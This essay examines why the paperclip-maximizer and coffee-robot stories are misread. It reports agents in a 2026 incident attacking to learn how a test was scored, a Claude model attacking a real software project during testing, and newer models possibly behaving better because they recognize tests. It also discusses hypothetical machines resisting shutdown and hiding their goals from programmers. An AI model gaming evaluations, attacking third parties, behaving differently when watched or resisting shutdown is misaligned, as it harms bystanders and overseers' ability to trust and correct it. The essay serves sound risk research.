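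The independent evaluator METR published its investigation of the incident in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Hugging Face had something the agents could use, and nothing in the findings suggests that they hated the company or anybody else.

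The finding doesn't settle whether Miessler was right about the order. An agent that wanted only to follow its instructions would have good reason to find out how the test was scored, since that would help it win. So would an agent whose training had left it wanting high scores for their own sake. In the first case people had specified a goal without saying enough about how to pursue it, and in the second the agent had learned a goal that nobody meant to give it. Researchers could tell the two cases apart with a test in which following the instructions properly lowers the score, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to see whether their AI was looking for it.

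METR also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The other 500 or so did not, which counts slightly against the idea that a single settled goal explains the whole episode, unless they never had the chance to join. This split fits better with the HAL essay's description of current agents as a "hot mess", unpredictable and often incoherent.

Another incident that July gives better evidence on whether a model knows that it is doing harm. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted. It replayed the situation and published the results in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately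 about such an attack, it often said attacking would be harmful.

This is hard to explain as ignorance, because the model could recognize the harm when asked about it. Making it smarter would not obviously have helped. It seems closer to the machine Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which can pass an ethics exam but acts on something other than its answers.

The resemblance isn't complete, because their machine has settled goals and the replays don't show that Claude had any. Claude may never have considered the harm while busy with the task, just as a driver who knows the danger may still glance at a phone. It may also have doubted that the person was real, whatever the researchers told it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models learning to recognize tests rather than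 becoming more concerned about the people they could harm.

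## What the changed versions cost the argument, and attempts to repair them

Whether the incidents of July 2026 support the paperclip argument depends on what the argument claims, and the story leaves some of its claims out. As a list of premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. A machine can be extremely good at planning and invention whatever its final goal is.
2. Able and well-meaning people may end up with a machine whose final goal leaves out most of what people care about.
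3. With almost any such goal, the machine would do better if it had more resources and nobody could interfere.
4. The machine may become powerful enough to take the resources and prevent the interference.

If all four are true, able and well-meaning people may build a machine that does enormous harm without hating anyone or misunderstanding anything.

The coffee argument concerns a single robot, so its premises are more specific:

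1. The robot takes whichever action has the highest expected value under its objective.
2. The objective counts delivered coffee and gives no value to letting people switch the robot off.
3. If someone switches the robot off on the way, the coffee doesn't arrive.
4. The robot knows about the switch, can disable it, and would lose less by doing so than it loses from the risk of an interruption.

The robot therefore won't simply let people switch it off, even though it has no survival instinct. Retellings usually skip the comparison of losses, which makes the conclusion look more certain than it is.

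*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes a careful version of the coffee argument from Russell's 2019 book, in which anything with a definite objective will act "as if it also has instrumental goals". By writing "as if", Russell avoids claiming that the machine has a survival instinct. He also wrote that such a machine would keep acquiring resources "without limit", but that is a separate claim, and it doesn't follow when the task is to fetch one cup of coffee.

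In the paperclip argument, the premise about an AI ending up with a bad goal is the hardest to establish. According to *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, published in AI Frontiers, the classic case treats each AI's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that goals are drawn at random. Any hair color can go with any height, but you can't infer from that how many tall redheads there are. Someone can therefore accept the thesis and still expect most AI systems to have decent goals.

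### What each change removes

Each of the changed versions replaces one of these premises with something easier to picture and easier to refute.

| Version | What drops out | Rebuttal that then succeeds | Remedy that seems enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal | Machines didn't evolve and have no emotions | Leave out emotions and the survival instinct |
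| Dim machine | A brilliant machine can have a worthless goal | A machine that can't follow a simple request could never outwit people | Explain the order better, or build a cleverer machine |
| Foolish maker | Able, well-meaning people can end up with the wrong goal | Nobody able to build such a machine would give it such an order | Choose a sensible goal |

The version with a foolish maker matters most in practice, because nearly every recent telling has somebody order the paperclips. A listener who hears that a factory manager told an AI to make as many as possible might reasonably reply that she would have asked for satisfied customers instead. Her reply removes only one of the ways an AI could end up with a bad goal, and it doesn't affect the premises about intelligence, resources or power. The company still has to train the AI to adopt the goal she chose, and in the earlier example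 of the tiny structures, rewarding the right thing wasn't enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that somebody gives a disastrous order and, independently, a 10% chance that training produces a disastrous goal. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Putting a sensible manager in charge removes the first risk and lowers the total to 10%. That is well worth doing, but a listener who knows only the factory version will think the total is now zero and see no reason to fund research on training.

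This change weakens the coffee robot example much less, since wanting coffee is already sensible. Reading the robot as malicious weakens the example far more. It is meant to show that a machine without a survival instinct may resist being switched off, and a robot that simply wants to live doesn't show that.

### Caplan answers a list

In March 2016, Yudkowsky answered a critic, Caplan, with premises instead of a story. Caplan had asked pessimists why the disasters they worried about were more convincing than the ones they didn't, and had named unfriendly AI as one he thought unlikely. Yudkowsky sent him four numbered statements and asked which he denied.

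Caplan accepted part of the statement on orthogonality, as described earlier. The statement on instrumental convergence was much more lurid, with the paperclip maximizer persuading its programmers that it was friendly and hiding its real thoughts until it was nearly certain of winning. Caplan's entire answer was "Agree." He conceded most of what the 2019 Facebook debate was about, even though he thought the danger as a whole was fanciful.

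He rejected the statement that AI might gain ability very rapidly or get far ahead of people. He thought the economist Robin Hanson had already won that argument against Yudkowsky. He also complained that calling something a "possibility" commits nobody to anything, and asked for a probability and a date. Yudkowsky agreed about probabilities but said that nobody could forecast the date. His own plans seemed to be based on a horizon of 8 to 40 years.

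In his last statement, Yudkowsky concluded from the other three that unfriendly AI was a critical problem. Caplan denied that this followed. He wrote that "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. In his view, Yudkowsky needed to show that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Caplan found that plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he found this no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

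He had found a real gap in Yudkowsky's list, which covered what goals are possible and what a paperclip maximizer would do, but not how likely anyone was to end up with one. Storytellers fill that gap with a factory manager, and Yudkowsky himself later filled it with training. A story can also skip the question without anybody noticing, because the machine already has its goal when the story starts.

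Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking which of three things Caplan believed: that a paperclip maximizer smarter than people wouldn't be dangerous, that one of roughly human intelligence wouldn't be dangerous and none would get much smarter, or that nobody would build one except on purpose. Caplan's post suggests a mixture of the last two. One reader objected that Caplan was ignoring bugs, which every large program has. This is a good objection for someone who accepts instrumental convergence, because if almost any goal that leaves people out is dangerous, a government could end up with a nasty AI without wanting one.

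Presenting the argument as a list can also mislead readers. Another reader gave each of the four statements a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. Multiplying is correct only if each figure is the chance that a statement is true given that the earlier ones are. Even if the result is right, a 6% chance that everyone dies is a reason to worry.

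In January 2017 the two men made a bet, which Caplan (2017) announced on his blog. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. For Caplan this is like lending money at about 5.5% a year above inflation. But the bet combines the claims that the list had separated. If the world still exists in 2030, the reason could be that AI improved slowly, that its goals turned out well, or that the trouble is late, since Yudkowsky's horizon ran to 2056.

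### What audiences take in

Nobody seems to have given different groups different versions of the paperclip maximizer or coffee robot story and asked them what went wrong and how to prevent it. The existing evidence is about related questions.

Some people do hold the objections that the changed versions invite. In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans about a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. About 5% of them said that AI wasn't capable of such harm, often because it had no feelings. One thought it would have no reason to take over because AIs "don't experience actual emotion". 8.8% said that people would stay in control. One respondent wrote that AI "will only do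 as programed", and another couldn't see why people couldn't just shut the computer off.

These replies are close to the rebuttals in the table, but at most about 47 people gave them. Far more said that other problems mattered more (36%), that AI wouldn't cause extinction (23.4%) or that it wasn't a threat yet (21.6%). The changed stories may therefore explain only a small part of public doubt, though Rethink Priorities warns that people's stated reasons may be rationalizations.

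Experts hold some of the same views. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, using objections from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers. Of those surveyed, 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Only 21% said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs.

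Agreeing with that last question doesn't show whether someone accepts the coffee argument or the malice reading. Someone who thinks clever machines will start to fear death would agree with it. Omohundro might too, while a careful reader of Russell might object to "spontaneously". So some of the 51% may have reached the same conclusion as safety researchers because of films they had seen. People who knew instrumental convergence better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The correlation may also reflect who took part, since Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety.

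In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few humanizing words, like *The Economist*'s "decides", change what readers believe. American participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about AI. Some read a version saying that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read one that mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they answered questions such as whether people might lose the ability to turn advanced AI off. In the 815 responses analyzed, the wording made little or no difference. A separate group read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views did shift. They also began to describe AI in more human terms.

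This is mildly reassuring about the effect of single verbs, but it concerns opinions about AI. A reader can misunderstand why a machine does harm without changing her mind about how dangerous it is.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) is more useful to people telling the story. Its four experiments, with 2,702 participants, described an AI as autonomous, as able to feel, as both or as neither. Autonomy increased the sense of threat more than the ability to feel did, and the latter's effect was inconsistent. Storytellers who add hatred to make the machine frightening may therefore be spoiling the argument without making the machine any more frightening.

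### Whether arguments move anyone

Field also gave each expert one of four readings at random, including an essay by Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention the risk of extinction. The experts rated Russell's essay the most convincing, but none of the readings changed their views by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 per reading, so the survey could have detected only a large effect.

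The research group AI Impacts ran a larger and more casual poll of the public. It had written out its arguments as short lists of premises in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The argument closest to the paperclip story is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems competent enough to achieve them. None of these premises involves an order, an emotion or a misunderstanding.

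In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument and estimated again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did better than arguments about dangerous new agents. A dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production came third for how compelling participants found it, so it is hard to be confident that they were judging the reasoning at all.

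In an earlier round, counterarguments appeared below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. Anyone who presents premises fairly, along with the best objections, should expect to persuade fewer people, which counts against the method only if its purpose was to persuade.

An hour of discussion seems to change people's views more than a paragraph does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event where Soares presented the case from his book and Greg Kestin, a physicist, raised objections. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. The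 audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the paper about his own talk. Still, newcomers' estimates changed most, so the first version people hear may matter a good deal.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could give one group the factory version and another a version in which the goal comes from training, then ask both whether a more sensible order would have prevented the disaster. With about 390 readers in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 50% of one group and 60% of the other would say yes.

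### In defense of the factory

The factory version survives because people can repeat it after hearing it once, while the argument in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is much harder to retell. The story's lesson is also true, since people do give powerful systems badly chosen goals, as Facebook did with clickthrough.

Russell teaches the same lesson with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then touched his food and his daughter. Interviewed for Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016), he describes a robot that "has some objective and pursues it brilliantly to the destruction of mankind" because the objective is wrong, so the machine in his version is still clever. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly avoids making the king seem stupid, pointing out that his wish may have looked desirable at first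 and that the provisions it needed were hard to foresee.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) formally models the Midas problem and examines when pursuing an incomplete goal does more harm than good. A much simpler example shows why the question is serious. Suppose a town has 100 tonnes of steel, and its value to the townspeople is the number of tonnes made into paperclips multiplied by the number left for everything else. With one tonne in paperclips, the value is 1 × 99 = 99. A machine told only to make paperclips raises this to 900 at ten tonnes and 2,500 at fifty. As the machine continues, the value falls to 900 at ninety tonnes and zero at a hundred.

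The factory story would hardly be about a fool if it were told so that, for the first half of the process, the order looked excellent and the owner who gave it looked shrewd. A weak machine that stopped at forty tonnes would pass every test.

AI researchers take this lesson seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked about Russell's argument, summarized as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, though respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now. Frightening stories also don't seem to displace other worries. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that accounts of existential risk made people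 more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

The simple version easily turns into a worse one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper arguing that states must regulate AI, has an AI "tasked with producing paper clips" and draws the right lesson about fixed objectives. But it then blames ambiguous instructions, and suggests that an AI might fail to see what any human would. Conn's article likewise has a household robot that cooks the family cat because it "doesn't understand" the cat's sentimental value. Clearer instructions or a smarter robot would solve both problems, and a government that believed AI's dangers could be fixed this way would have little reason to regulate.

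The Midas story also leaves out the problem of the off switch. Midas asks the god to take the gift back, and the god lets him wash it away in a river, whereas a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off. The stories of Midas and the coffee robot therefore work better together than either does alone.

### Repairing the stories

Using several examples, as a LessWrong commenter suggested, should help if listeners misunderstand each one differently. Suppose four in ten people misread any given story. Only about 6% (0.4³) will misread three stories if their mistakes are unrelated, but the figure stays at 40% if all three stories lead to the same mistake. The usual three do lead to the same mistake. Somebody orders the paperclips, somebody sends the robot for coffee, and Midas makes his own wish, so a listener who hears all three will be even more convinced that the danger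 lies in asking for the wrong thing.

At least one example should involve an AI with a goal that nobody asked for. The AI that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin is a good choice because it is real and nobody can mistake it for a villain. But it is also harmless, so a second story should show why a wrong goal could matter.

Telling the specified-goal and learned-goal versions side by side addresses the mistake more directly. The learned-goal version can be short. A company trains an AI by rewarding it only for pleasing customers. The AI ends up pursuing something else that happened to go along with pleased customers during training. It fully understands what the company wanted, but it can get more of the other thing if nobody can switch it off. This version explains who chose the goal, what the machine understands and why it resists being switched off. It is less funny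 than the factory, and a listener may fairly ask how likely such a goal is. Caplan asked the same question, and researchers still dispute the answer.

The simplest repair is to say outright who chose the goal. If the teller says "its owners asked for paperclips" or "nobody asked for paperclips", the listener knows which argument is coming. A teller who says nobody asked for them must then explain how a machine could end up with that goal. The name "squiggle maximizer" was an attempt to make this repair with a noun, but naming a strange object doesn't explain where the goal came from.
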